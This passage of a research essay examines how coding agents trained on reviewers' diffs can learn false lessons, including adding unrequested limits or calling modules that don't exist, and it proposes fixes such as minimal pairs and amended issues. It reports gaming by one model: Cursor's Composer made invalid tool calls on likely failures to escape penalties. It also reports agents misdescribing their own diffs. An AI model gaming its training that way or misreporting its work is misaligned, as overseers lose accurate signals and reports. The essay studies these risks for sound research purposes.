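The same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened 3.0%. The shares varied a lot between agents, with people opening 38.4% of the fixes to Codex's merges but only 5.0% of those to Copilot's. Collecting only human edits would therefore miss most of these fixes.

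Verification also widened the measured gap between agents' and people's work. Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). With unverified candidates, the ratio was 1.41, so counting every later "fix" in a shared file may have hidden part of the difference.

### What a judge has to read

To judge a human diff, a model needs more than the two diffs and their descriptions. In the web shop, leaving out any of the following would invite a particular mistake:

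| Missing input | Edit affected | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| the issue and the prompt | A | the new offset looks like a free choice between counting pages from 0 and from 1 |
| the old base and the main branch's history | B | the agent appears to have called a module that never existed |
| the review comments with their timestamps | C | the cap looks like a safeguard that the agent forgot |
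| the project's written rules | D and E | the judge can't tell a preference from a breach of a rule |
| the agent's own version | all five | the judge can't tell the reviewer's work from the agent's |

Giving the judge the comment about the cap without its date could be worse than leaving the comment out, because the cap would look like an instruction the agent had ignored. The issue's text also needs a date.

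Altunhan and colleagues trained models on a related task, deciding whether a pull request matches its issue exactly, is missing something, contains something unrelated, or has both problems. The diff, the issue text and the pull request's description influenced the best open model most, though these aren't necessarily the inputs it should have relied on.

Such a classifier might also help with human diffs if run on both R (the agent patch replayed on the new base) and F (the merged version), with the original issue as the reference. It should label R as missing something, because page 1 is wrong, and F as containing something unrelated, because the issue doesn't ask for a cap. Together, the labels would suggest that people had both repaired and extended the patch, but wouldn't show on which lines.

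### Persuasive commit messages

Descriptions can mislead a judge because people write them to summarise a change, not to assign blame. A message such as "Fix broken pagination" for all five edits in the web shop could lead a judge to treat the cap and the new module name as repairs too.

Models do rely on such messages. In *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, adding the message cut the trained model's loss from 0.15 to 0.10. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because each artificial commit combines the messages of all its original commits and so describes every purpose, while a real message for a mixed commit often mentions only one purpose.

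A misleading commit message can also make a model keep reconsidering a correct repair that conflicts with it, as happened in one attempt that Jiang, Kim and colleagues describe. RucTangle writes its own commit messages, so one model's wrong guess about a change's purpose can mislead the next model. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own diffs in pull requests.

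A convincing explanation from the judge doesn't prove that its grouping is correct either. Four developers gave ColaUntangle's explanations an average of 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, usefulness and similarity to human reasoning, but these ratings don't measure whether the grouping was correct.

One precaution is to ask the judge for a verdict on each edit twice, first without any commit messages and then with them. If the verdict changes, a person can check whether the message added a fact about the edit or only labelled it.

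The judge should also have to quote the demand that the agent's patch failed to meet, give its date, and supply an input that shows the failure. For edit A, it can quote the issue and propose `list_orders(1, 20)`. For edit C, it can propose a request for 500 orders, but the only demand it can quote is the maintainer's later comment.

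## What would a coding agent learn from wrongly attributed edits?

Separating edits by cause takes tests, records and careful judgement, so a team may be tempted to skip this work and train its agent on every human diff as if each edit were a correction. What the agent then learns depends on how the team turns edits into a training signal.

### Three training signals from one diff

Misra and colleagues describe three training signals, all of which use the context *x*, the agent patch *y* and the merged version *y′*. In the web shop, *x* is the issue, the prompt and the old base.

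Imitation trains the agent to reproduce the whole merged version, including the cap on `size` and the quotation marks in the neighbouring function. Preference learning only trains it to make *y′* more likely relative to *y*.

When the amount of editing serves as a cost, a second model learns to predict how much people will edit a given response. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out responses and shifts towards those with a low predicted cost. Counted in single characters, the web shop's edits add up like this:

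| Edit | Cause | Characters changed | Likely lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, page offset | correction | 6 | start page 1 at the first order (right) |
| B, module name | adaptation | 5 | call modules that the project doesn't have |
| C, cap on `size` | scope change | 26 | add limits that nobody asked for |
| D, variable name | style edit | 8 | use one team's names everywhere |
| E, quotation marks | style edit | 2 | change code that the task doesn't concern |

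An agent that anticipated edits B to E but still returned the wrong page would avoid 41 of the 47 changes (87%), while one that only got the page right would avoid 6 (13%).

### What Misra and colleagues assume and find

Misra and colleagues define the best response as the one people are expected to edit least, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They assume that people turn a worse response into a better one more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much better it is. They also assume that people always have some chance of editing a response into the best one.

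That definition suits an email that somebody drafts and sends, but it gives an odd result for edit B. If the agent had called `store` before that module existed, the patch would have crashed on its own base, yet it would have counted as better under this definition because the reviewer would have had one fewer edit to make.

In the experiments, a language model played a user who edited summaries and emails, not code, to suit hidden preferences such as "brief". A thorough user applied every preference to each text, while a partial user applied only some of them. After training on one or the other, each model wrote 200 new texts for the thorough user. The figures are the word-level edits that this user still made, per word of the agent's response:

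| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| preference learning | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

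Imitating partial edits barely improved the summaries, because the edited texts were still far from what the user wanted. Preference learning from thorough edits produced worse summaries than no training did. No method was best in every case. The researchers didn't run the method that uses edit cost, because it was hard to implement.

These results show that a model can learn something from edits when every edit serves a preference of the person who later judges the output. They don't show the effect of misattributed edits because there were none. The simulated user had all its preferences before the agent started writing, and nobody renamed anything in the meantime.

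### The preference loss compares whole versions

For preference learning, Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one pair of versions, its loss is

loss = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x) ) − ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the same model before training. π(y′|x) is the probability that the model outputs *y′* given *x*. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training lowers the loss by making *y′* more likely and *y* less likely than they were at the start.

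The loss has no separate term for each edit. The log-probability ln π(y′|x) is a sum with one term for each token (a short piece of text) in *y′*. A training step applies the same multiplier to all of these terms, so the `1` in edit A gets no more weight than the `100` in edit C. The text that both versions share largely cancels out, which leaves all five edits together. Of these, the line with the cap contributes more tokens than the page offset does.

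The formula doesn't mark edit A as the reason for the preference. If the reviewer had overlooked the page offset and made only edits B to E, the loss would have had the same form and would still have trained the model to prefer the merged version.

### A case with one feature

The assumption about how people edit leads to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Suppose a version scores *w* if it has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else matters. Pairs in which both versions have the feature, or neither does, carry no information about *w*. In the remaining pairs, suppose that the merged version is the one with the feature 80% of the time. The fit then chooses *w* to maximise

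0.8 · ln σ(w) + 0.2 · ln σ(−w)

The maximum is where σ(w) = 0.8, so w = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The weight is 1.39 whether the feature is a correct page offset or a cap on `size`, because the calculation uses only how often the feature is on the merged side, not how it got there.

DPO can turn a moderate weight into a strong habit. Its score for a version is β times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made that version. If a feature is on the preferred side four times out of five, the score difference is 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. With β at 0.1, a perfect fit would need a logarithm of 13.9, which multiplies the odds of the feature by about a million (4 to the power of 10). Training normally stops before that point, but it still moves the odds in the same direction.

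A second problem arises when two features always occur together. If every merged version that repairs a page offset also caps the page size, the data determine only the sum of the two features' weights, and the fit can split that sum between them in any way. *CIVIL* (2025) gives an example from robotics. A person teaches a robot to make coffee, and in every lesson the cup stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl instead of the cup, and it will still succeed in every lesson.

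More varied examples solve the second problem but not the first. Once some merged versions have a cap and no repaired offset, the fit can separate the two weights. The cap still gets a positive weight of its own because reviewers did add it, though not to correct a mistake by the agent.

### The false lesson from each cause

Edit B replaces a module name that the agent could see with one that it couldn't. The name `store` itself matters little, since few other projects will have renamed the same module. But an agent that learns the more general lesson, that good code calls things that aren't in the project, will write patches that crash. Jeong and colleagues found the same risk in clinical notes, where clinicians' edits often relied on facts the model had never received.

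Edit C is more dangerous because its false lesson produces code that runs. Suppose a developer on another project asks for a function that returns all of a month's orders for the accounts. An agent that has learned to cap list sizes adds `min(size, 100)`, and the function returns only 100 of the month's 5,000 orders, with no error message. The accountant gets a total that is too low because the agent mistook edit C for an error correction.

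Whether edit D teaches anything false depends on who will use the agent. Misra and colleagues point out that the same methods can adapt a model to one person or group. If the web shop's team trains an agent for its own use, it is reasonable for the agent to learn the name `orders`. In a project that uses `rows` throughout, using `orders` makes the code less consistent. Reviewers there will probably change the name back, and if their edits also become training data, they will partly reverse what the agent learned.

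An agent can learn from edit E to tidy up neighbouring functions while it adds a new one. Each change may be harmless, but reviewers have to read lines unrelated to the task, and every extra line could break something.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from edit A. If it learns only to subtract 1 from page numbers, it will be wrong in a project that counts pages from 0. To learn the right lesson, it has to connect the edit with the issue's statement that the first page is page 1.

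### Random errors shrink, systematic ones don't

Reviewers sometimes make a patch worse by accident, and records sometimes mix up the two versions. Suppose these errors reverse one pair in ten at random. A feature that people truly prefer 80% of the time is then on the merged side in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the pairs, and its weight falls from 1.39 to 1.05, which is smaller but still positive. A feature that nobody cares about stays at 50%, so its expected weight is 0, and more data brings the estimate closer to 0.

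Scope changes are different because reviewers who add a requirement during review push the code in the same direction each time. If the merged version has caps in 80% of the pairs that differ on them, a fit on 100 such pairs gives caps a weight of 1.39, with a 95% margin of about 0.49. With 10,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.05. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but it still measures what reviewers add rather than what agents get wrong.

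Random error can also do harm. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots on preferences between pairs of movements and tried four kinds of noise, including one that reversed 10% of the labels at random. Noise made the robots perform much worse, even when the learned scores predicted new preferences as well as before. The calculation above holds for a single weight in familiar cases, but a policy trained to maximise its score may find high-scoring behaviour in situations the data didn't cover.

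Wrongly blamed patches may do limited damage. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Egashira and colleagues, which found that learning is mostly delayed when a checker systematically rejects correct answers, but can stall or collapse when it systematically accepts wrong ones. Counting a scope change as a correction resembles rejecting a correct answer, because it penalizes a patch that met its specification. But the analysis concerns pass-or-fail rewards, and a human diff also gives the model code to copy that the specification didn't request.

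### Bug prediction from tangled commits

Programs that predict bugs have long trained on data with a similar fault, because a commit that mixes a bug fix with other changes makes files unrelated to the bug look buggy. *The impact of tangled code changes on defect prediction models* found that such commits linked at least 16.6% of source files in five Java projects to unrelated bug reports.

The effect of tangling depended on what the model predicted. Tangling made no significant difference to models that only predicted whether a file had any bugs, but models that predicted numbers became between 5% and 200% more accurate after untangling. This is plausibly because a file with three real bugs and one false one is still correctly labeled buggy, but its bug count is wrong. If the same holds for human diffs, tangling should do less harm to a signal that records only whether a patch needed a correction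 than to one that measures how much people edited.

More recent evidence is indirect. In *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025) used a language model to remove unrelated changes from the bug data of 49 projects. Measurements of the code, which many bug predictors use as input, then differed more clearly between buggy and other methods. Opu and colleagues present better predictions as a likely benefit, but they did not measure them.

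### Causal confusion

A model that learns by copying an expert can pick up a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive a car from recordings. If the recordings show the dashboard, the model can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This rule fits the recordings perfectly because the light always accompanies braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model doesn't brake.

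In tests on several control tasks and video games, models that could see the expert's previous action needed many more demonstrations to match models that couldn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the models with this extra information predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

A coding agent could learn to rely on information that exists only after review. Suppose a team builds the context *x* from the project after the merge, when it already contains the reviewer's test that expects at most 100 orders. The model can learn to copy the limit from the test. In a new task, nobody has written that test yet, because it results from the review.

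Tien and colleagues found the same kind of failure in preference learning, with up to 52,326 comparisons per task:

| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned scores | Success with true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun quickly because fast movement happened to correlate with good scores in the training data. A team that checked only how well its model predicts which version reviewers prefer would have missed this problem.

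In the variant of the feeding task closest to edits B and C, the learner couldn't observe the food, although the preferences depended on it. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot given the true scores succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited view, so the missing information interfered with learning the scores rather than with moving the spoon. Reviewers' edits can likewise depend on a later comment or a renamed module that the agent never saw.

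These older experiments used small networks with no prior training. A large language model has already learned a good deal about why programmers subtract 1 from a page number, so it may avoid the crudest confusions.

### Robots that misread corrections

Blaming an edit on the wrong cause has a close parallel in robotics. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to change how it moves. The robot interprets each push using a fixed list of things that people might care about, such as the height above the table.

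In one task, the cup was tilted and people turned it upright, but the robot's list didn't include the cup's angle. Turning the cup also moved the arm up or down a little. The usual method shifts the robot's estimate of what people want in proportion to such changes, so the estimate wrongly came to include a preference about height. The arm began swinging up and down, and people had to correct things that had been right before. An earlier paper on the method, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), calls this "unintended learning".

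Bobu and colleagues had the robot first estimate whether any reason on its list explained the push. A person who wants the arm lower pushes straight down, so a mostly sideways push is unlikely to mean that. The less likely the explanation, the less the robot learned from the push. In a study with 12 participants, this significantly reduced errors when the reason for a push wasn't on the list and made no significant difference when it was.

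The method failed when a wrong explanation fitted well. People who wanted to keep coffee away from their bodies sometimes also steered it around a laptop. The robot had a measure of distance to the laptop but not to a person, and it concluded with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Edit C could lead to the same mistake. The maintainer's comment isn't in *x*, but the rule "functions with a `size` parameter need a limit" explains the new line quite well.

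### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The obvious test is to train one coding agent on whole human diffs and another on only the corrections, then give both the same new tasks. A literature search found no such comparison.

The closest study, by Zhang and colleagues, looked at tests instead of edits. They examined SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, in which hidden tests decide whether a patch earns a reward. Two language models looked for tests that reject reasonable fixes, and a task counted only if its tests rejected such a fix when run. Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) met this standard. About half of these involved behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for, much like the cap on `size`.

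The training method has the model write eight patches for the same task and reinforces those that score better than the others. If some patches fail only because they lack a detail that the issue never mentions, training reinforces the patches that happen to include it. Adding the missing requirement to the issue raised the number of passing patches by an average of 2.1 out of 8. In one task, a single added sentence raised it from zero to seven, so the model could already write the code and lacked only the instruction.

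Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three training runs. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved didn't help. When all eight patches for a task fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them, so the harmful tasks are the ones it sometimes solves.

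This is evidence that penalizing an agent for missing unstated requirements makes it perform worse, though the effect is modest. The two sets shared 314 tasks, which limits how much their results could differ. Accepting wrong patches seemed to matter less, since adding tests that caught a quarter of them made no detectable difference.

Two other papers are related to this question but don't answer it. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) compares cleaned pull requests with a standard version of the data, but it changes the format, the selection of files and the use of issue texts at the same time. Jiang, Kim and colleagues showed that separated commits help agents repair bugs, but the agents read those commits while working and didn't train on them.

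### Could scale wash out the incidental edits?

AI developers already train on large amounts of human code changes without sorting the changed lines by why they were changed. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used about 50 billion tokens of diffs from pull requests, selected by coarse rules such as at least five stars for the project and at most three changed Python files. One might argue that the incidental edits cancel out across so much data from so many projects, and only the useful patterns remain.

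This works for features that different people change in opposite directions. If half of the teams rename `rows` to `orders` and the other half do the reverse, the weight is 0. The balance doesn't have to be exact, since a split of 55% to 45% gives a weight of only 0.20, compared with 1.39 for 80% to 20%. Quotation marks, layout and most names probably fall into this group. The number 100 probably does too, because other projects choose other limits.

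The general pattern behind edit C may not be offset by opposite edits, since reviewers can more easily think of something to add than something to withdraw. But reviewers do make edits that counter each of the false lessons. They delete needless checks that an agent added, replace calls to functions it invented, and remove changes unrelated to the task. If such edits outnumber the misleading ones, the agent learns the right lesson on balance. The studies of agents' pull requests don't report these ratios.

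Variety also helps if the model can see what the edits depend on. With the surrounding code in the context, renaming edits from a thousand projects can teach it to follow whatever pattern a project already uses, which is better than any fixed preference. If an edit depended on a comment that was never in the context, no amount of data can teach the model that connection. Other training may also remove some false lessons. An agent that calls missing modules will fail its tests at once, but one that adds unrequested limits will pass unless a test exceeds them.

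If incidental edits carried over, agents should change more code than they need to. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took 6,728 agent patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, undid one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in an agent patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch. The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the additional edits were tests and documentation, and only 5% changed comments or formatting. So there is little sign of the lesson from edit E.

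More of the unneeded code resembles edit C. Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues could check further, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising an error for inputs near those in the issue. Some of these blocks may still be useful, because the tests don't cover everything. A stricter check also counted a block as needed if undoing it changed behaviour in the same way as in the developer's patch. Under that check, the comparison reversed, and agents did worse than developers by 4.5 percentage points.

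The study didn't trace any of this back to training data. Agents that had learned to copy developers' patches, including the incidental edits, would also write about as much unneeded code as developers, so the similarity doesn't rule out that the incidental edits affected what the agents learned.

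## How can training use edits whose cause is uncertain?

An edit that corrects no error can still be a good training example. A model learns false lessons from such an edit when the training data pair it with a context that doesn't explain it. Once a team knows why the edit was made, it can often fix the example by changing the context or what it compares the edit with.

### One diff, four training examples

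A correction works best as a *minimal pair*, meaning two versions that differ only in the repair. For the web shop, the context is the original issue, the prompt and the old base, and the pair looks like this:

```python
# rejected: the agent patch
def list_orders(page, size):
    start = page * size
    rows = db.fetch_orders(start, size)
    return [to_json(row) for row in rows]

# preferred: the agent patch with edit A only
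def list_orders(page, size):
    start = (page - 1) * size
    rows = db.fetch_orders(start, size)
    return [to_json(row) for row in rows]
```

The earlier test runs showed that edit A is enough by itself on the old base. In the preference loss, everything before the offset cancels exactly. The text after the offset is the same in both versions but follows different code, so it may still contribute a little to the loss.

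The agent could still just learn to subtract 1 from page numbers. To guard against that, training can include a mirrored pair in which the issue numbers pages from 0 and the two versions swap places.

For the cap on `size`, the team adds the new requirement to the issue:

> Add a function `list_orders(page, size)` that returns one page of orders. The first page has the number 1. **Treat any page size above 100 as 100.**

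The last sentence is more specific than the maintainer's comment, which left open whether a larger request should fail or return 100 orders. But that sentence shouldn't contain the finished line of code, or the agent will only practise copying. A second pair uses the original issue and marks the uncapped version as preferred, which trains the agent to add a limit only when somebody asks for one.

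Edit B becomes valid for training when the agent works on the new base, where it can see the `store` module. The agent then learns to call modules the project has, which is the opposite of the false lesson. Edit D needs a record of this project's preferences.

| Edit | Context | Rejected version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | original issue, old base | agent patch | agent patch with A |
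| B | original issue, new base | agent patch with A | agent patch with A and B |
| C | amended issue, old base | agent patch with A | agent patch with A and C |
| D | original issue, old base, the project's preferences | agent patch with A | agent patch with A and D |

Edit E needs no example, since a formatter can choose quotation marks without any training.

### Writing a project's preferences down

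A team can also use style edits without training the model at all. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, propose a framework called PRELUDE, in which an agent infers a written description of what its user likes and follows it in later tasks. Their method for doing this, CIPHER, repeats four steps:

1. It finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and looks up the preferences it noted for them.
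2. A language model merges these notes into one description, which the agent follows when it writes its response.
3. The user edits the response.
4. If the edits are minor, CIPHER stores the same description with the new task. Otherwise it asks the language model which preference would best explain the edits, and stores the answer.

Gao and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose wishes depended on the type of source text. For example, the user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a children's story for news articles. The figures are the tokens this user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 tasks, averaged over three runs:

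| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| no learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| one general preference, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| one general preference, inferred from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER (best variant for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| the true preference, given to the agent | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. For summaries, applying one general preference to every source worked worse than applying none, presumably because it gave the agent a style that was wrong for most sources. An agent that serves many projects should therefore store the preference for the name `orders` under the web shop project, not as a general rule.

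The inferred descriptions were often wrong. On the summary tasks, the best variant's description was closest to the correct preference, out of five, only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a test with three people, CIPHER's summaries needed an average of 211 tokens of editing, compared with 98 when the agent knew the true preference.

PRELUDE also assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit. If CIPHER received the web shop's whole diff, the language model might well write a note that this user likes lists of at most 100 items, so CIPHER should receive only the style edits. A wrong note does less harm than a wrong lesson trained into the model's weights, though, because the maintainer can read and delete the note.

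### What a good detector leaves behind

All this requires knowing the cause of each edit. Suppose that 20 of 100 edits are corrections, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the other edits. It flags 18 corrections and 8 other edits, so only 69% of the edits it flags are corrections, even though it classifies 90% of all edits correctly.

The result depends heavily on the base rate:

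| Corrections per 100 edits | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

To reach 90% precision when 20 of 100 edits are corrections, the detector could wrongly flag only 2 of the other 80. The detector is still far better than none, since treating every edit as a correction gives 20% precision.

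The 8 wrongly flagged edits are probably similar to each other. A detector that wrongly classifies one cap on page size as a repair is likely to do the same with the next one, so more data won't average these errors out.

### Discarding, weighting or masking

A cautious team can discard every edit whose cause is unclear. This raises precision but changes which corrections the agent trains on. Suppose that 12 of the 20 corrections are small and have tests, while 8 are larger and have none. If the team can determine the cause of 10 small ones and 2 large ones, the share of large corrections drops from 40% to 17%. The agent then trains mostly on small fixes, such as wrong offsets, and rarely on repairs that span several files. BugBuilder would introduce this bias because it isolated a fix in 40% of its commits and worked best on short ones.

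Filters meant for other purposes can have the same effect. When Liang and colleagues collected edits of AI-written code, they kept a snapshot only if it was still similar enough to the original completion, or if the developer had removed the completion entirely. About two thirds of the snippets met the threshold. The rule is a reasonable way to check that a snippet is still the same piece of code, but it discards many heavy rewrites.

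Weighting keeps every edit and multiplies its term in the loss by the estimated probability that it is a correction. This does less than one might expect. In the earlier one-feature example, merged versions had the cap in 80% of the pairs that differed on it, and the cap got a weight of 1.39. If a judge gives all these pairs a probability of 0.3, training maximises

0.3 · [ 0.8 · ln σ(w) + 0.2 · ln σ(−w) ]

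and the maximum is still at 1.39. The factor matters only if something else in the training pulls against the cap.

Treating the remaining 0.7 as a tie between the two versions works better. The effective share of pairs that favour the cap is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59, and the weight falls to 0.36. A page offset that the judge rates as a correction with probability 0.9 keeps a weight of 1.21. The method still favours easy cases, because a large repair gets a weak signal if the judge is unsure about it. And if the judge is wrongly 90% sure that caps are corrections, the cap also keeps a weight of 1.21.

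Masking limits the loss to chosen tokens. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) has a model debug a program until it passes its tests, pairs the final version with the one before it, and trains only on the tokens in the faulty region. *Focused-DPO* (2025) instead gives extra weight to the middle part of the code, which it identifies as the most error-prone.

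In a human diff, a mask could select the tokens of edit A and ignore the rest. But the ignored text stays in the model's context while it learns the selected tokens. In the Closure Compiler commit described earlier, the repair used a variable that a refactoring had introduced. If the team masked the refactoring, the model would learn to use the variable without learning to define it. Masked imitation also has trouble with deletions, such as when a reviewer removes a log message that contains email addresses, because the merged version has no new tokens to select. Preference learning can handle this case by making the deleted tokens less likely.

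Some evidence supports favouring edits that change behaviour. Liang and colleagues trained six small models on their unsorted edits to predict the final code from the developer's first edit. On 15 specially written problems, similarity to the expected code (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.32 for customising edits and 0.30 for quality edits, but only 0.07 for edits that changed functionality. The test was small, and code can resemble the expected answer without being correct. Still, training on unsorted edits may teach surface changes more readily than the kind of edit that most often repairs a defect.

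### What developers have published about filtering

Companies that build coding tools have described some of their filters, and several of these caused problems of their own.

GitHub first trained the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predicts a developer's next change, on internal pull requests. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a language model without the extra training. GitHub attributes this to the data, which showed finished changes without the intermediate steps and contained almost no cases where the right action was to leave the code alone. It then recorded editing sessions from volunteers and found that a small, carefully selected set worked better than a larger one. Later, it used language models to filter out "ambiguous or low-signal samples", but it gives no figures for what this removed.

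*Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a model in the same product that suggests where in a file to edit next. The model suggested jumps too often because its training data had far fewer examples of staying put than of jumping. Adding more examples of staying put made both kinds of prediction more accurate. A team that trains only on edited patches could create a similar imbalance, so it should also include agent patches that people reviewed and left unchanged.

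A model can learn to exploit the discarding of training examples. Jackson and colleagues at first dropped examples in which Cursor's Composer model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Counting those calls as failures fixed this. If a team discarded every patch whose edits it couldn't classify, an agent in continuous training might similarly learn to write patches that are hard to judge.

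None of these accounts describes sorting human edits by cause. Cursor measures how often an agent's edits persist in the code base, and reports an improvement of 2.28%. But if a colleague renames a module, a correct line can look like a failure by that measure.

### Losses that expect reversed preferences

Another approach accepts that some training pairs are wrong and changes the loss to tolerate them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded preference has the same known probability ε of being the reverse of the true one. If L(y′ ≻ y) is the ordinary loss for a recorded preference for *y′* over *y*, their robust loss is

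[ (1 − ε) · L(y′ ≻ y) − ε · L(y ≻ y′) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction removes what the reversed pairs add on average. In the earlier example, reversing 10% of the pairs lowered a feature's share from 80% to 74%. The robust loss restores the original share, since (0.9 × 0.74 − 0.1 × 0.26) / 0.8 = 80%. An older variant called conservative DPO adds the two terms instead of subtracting and gives 69%, which is further from the true 80% than the unadjusted 74%.

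In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews and reversed preferences with probability ε = 0.4. The average score was 0.99 with the robust loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with the conservative variant. However, the robust loss's error bound grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), so at ε = 0.4 it needs 25 times as many pairs for the same guarantee as with clean data.

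Later papers question whether one error rate can fit all examples. *CompassDPO* (2026) finds that a single global correction isn't enough at higher reversal rates, even when the reversals are random. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate probability of reversal for each pair from features such as its length. Xu and colleagues tested this method after reversing 40% of the pairs based on their content. A small model trained with it predicted the true preference 70.8% of the time, compared with 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing, with the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) still describes errors that depend on the example as an open problem.

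But in edit C, the maintainer really does prefer the version with the cap, so the recorded preference is correct, not reversed. The context is incomplete because it lacks the comment. If merged versions have the cap in 80% of the pairs and a team applies the robust loss with ε = 0.1, the loss treats some of the other 20% as errors. This raises the effective share to 87.5% and the cap's weight from 1.39 to 1.95, strengthening the false lesson.

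Estimating a probability for each pair doesn't solve this either. When Xu and colleagues' method assigns a reversal a probability above 50%, it can train the model towards the rejected version. For the web shop's whole diff, this would remove the cap but also bring back the wrong page offset.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for systematic label errors, such as always favouring the first of two answers, and shows that randomly swapping the answers' order makes these errors symmetric. Swapping the order of the agent patch and the merged version doesn't change which one has the cap, so a label that wrongly favours the version with the cap would still favour it.

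These losses still help with the errors they were designed for, such as records that mix up the two versions. For a scope change, the team has to amend the issue.

### Recording the reason while somebody knows it

A reviewer can prevent much of the uncertainty by making separate commits in a sensible order. In the web shop, that would be:

1. Fix the page offset on the agent's own branch, before rebasing, and add the test for it.
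2. Rebase the branch and change `db` to `store`.
3. Add the cap with its test, and link to the maintainer's comment.
4. Change the variable name and the quotation marks.

The versions of the function before and after the first commit then form the minimal pair described above, and nobody has to reconstruct it. The team has to save the original commits because the rebase rewrites them.

Few reviewers will do this for every patch, but they may answer a one-click question. The review tool could ask what prompted an edit and offer these answers: the issue or prompt, a project rule, a change on the main branch, a new request, personal preference, or "not sure". It shouldn't ask whether the agent was at fault, which somebody else has to check. "Not sure" has to be as easy to click as the others, or people will guess.

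The tool could ask reviewers about one in ten edits, chosen at random, rather than every edit. Random selection also avoids a sample made up of the errors that annoyed reviewers most. The team can use the answers to estimate what share of its edits are corrections, and to check whether edits that the detector rates at 90% are corrections nine times out of ten.

When the agent submits a patch, its software can save the prompt and the current text of the issue along with the patch and its base. A team that saves these can still build the training examples months later, when a better detector is available.
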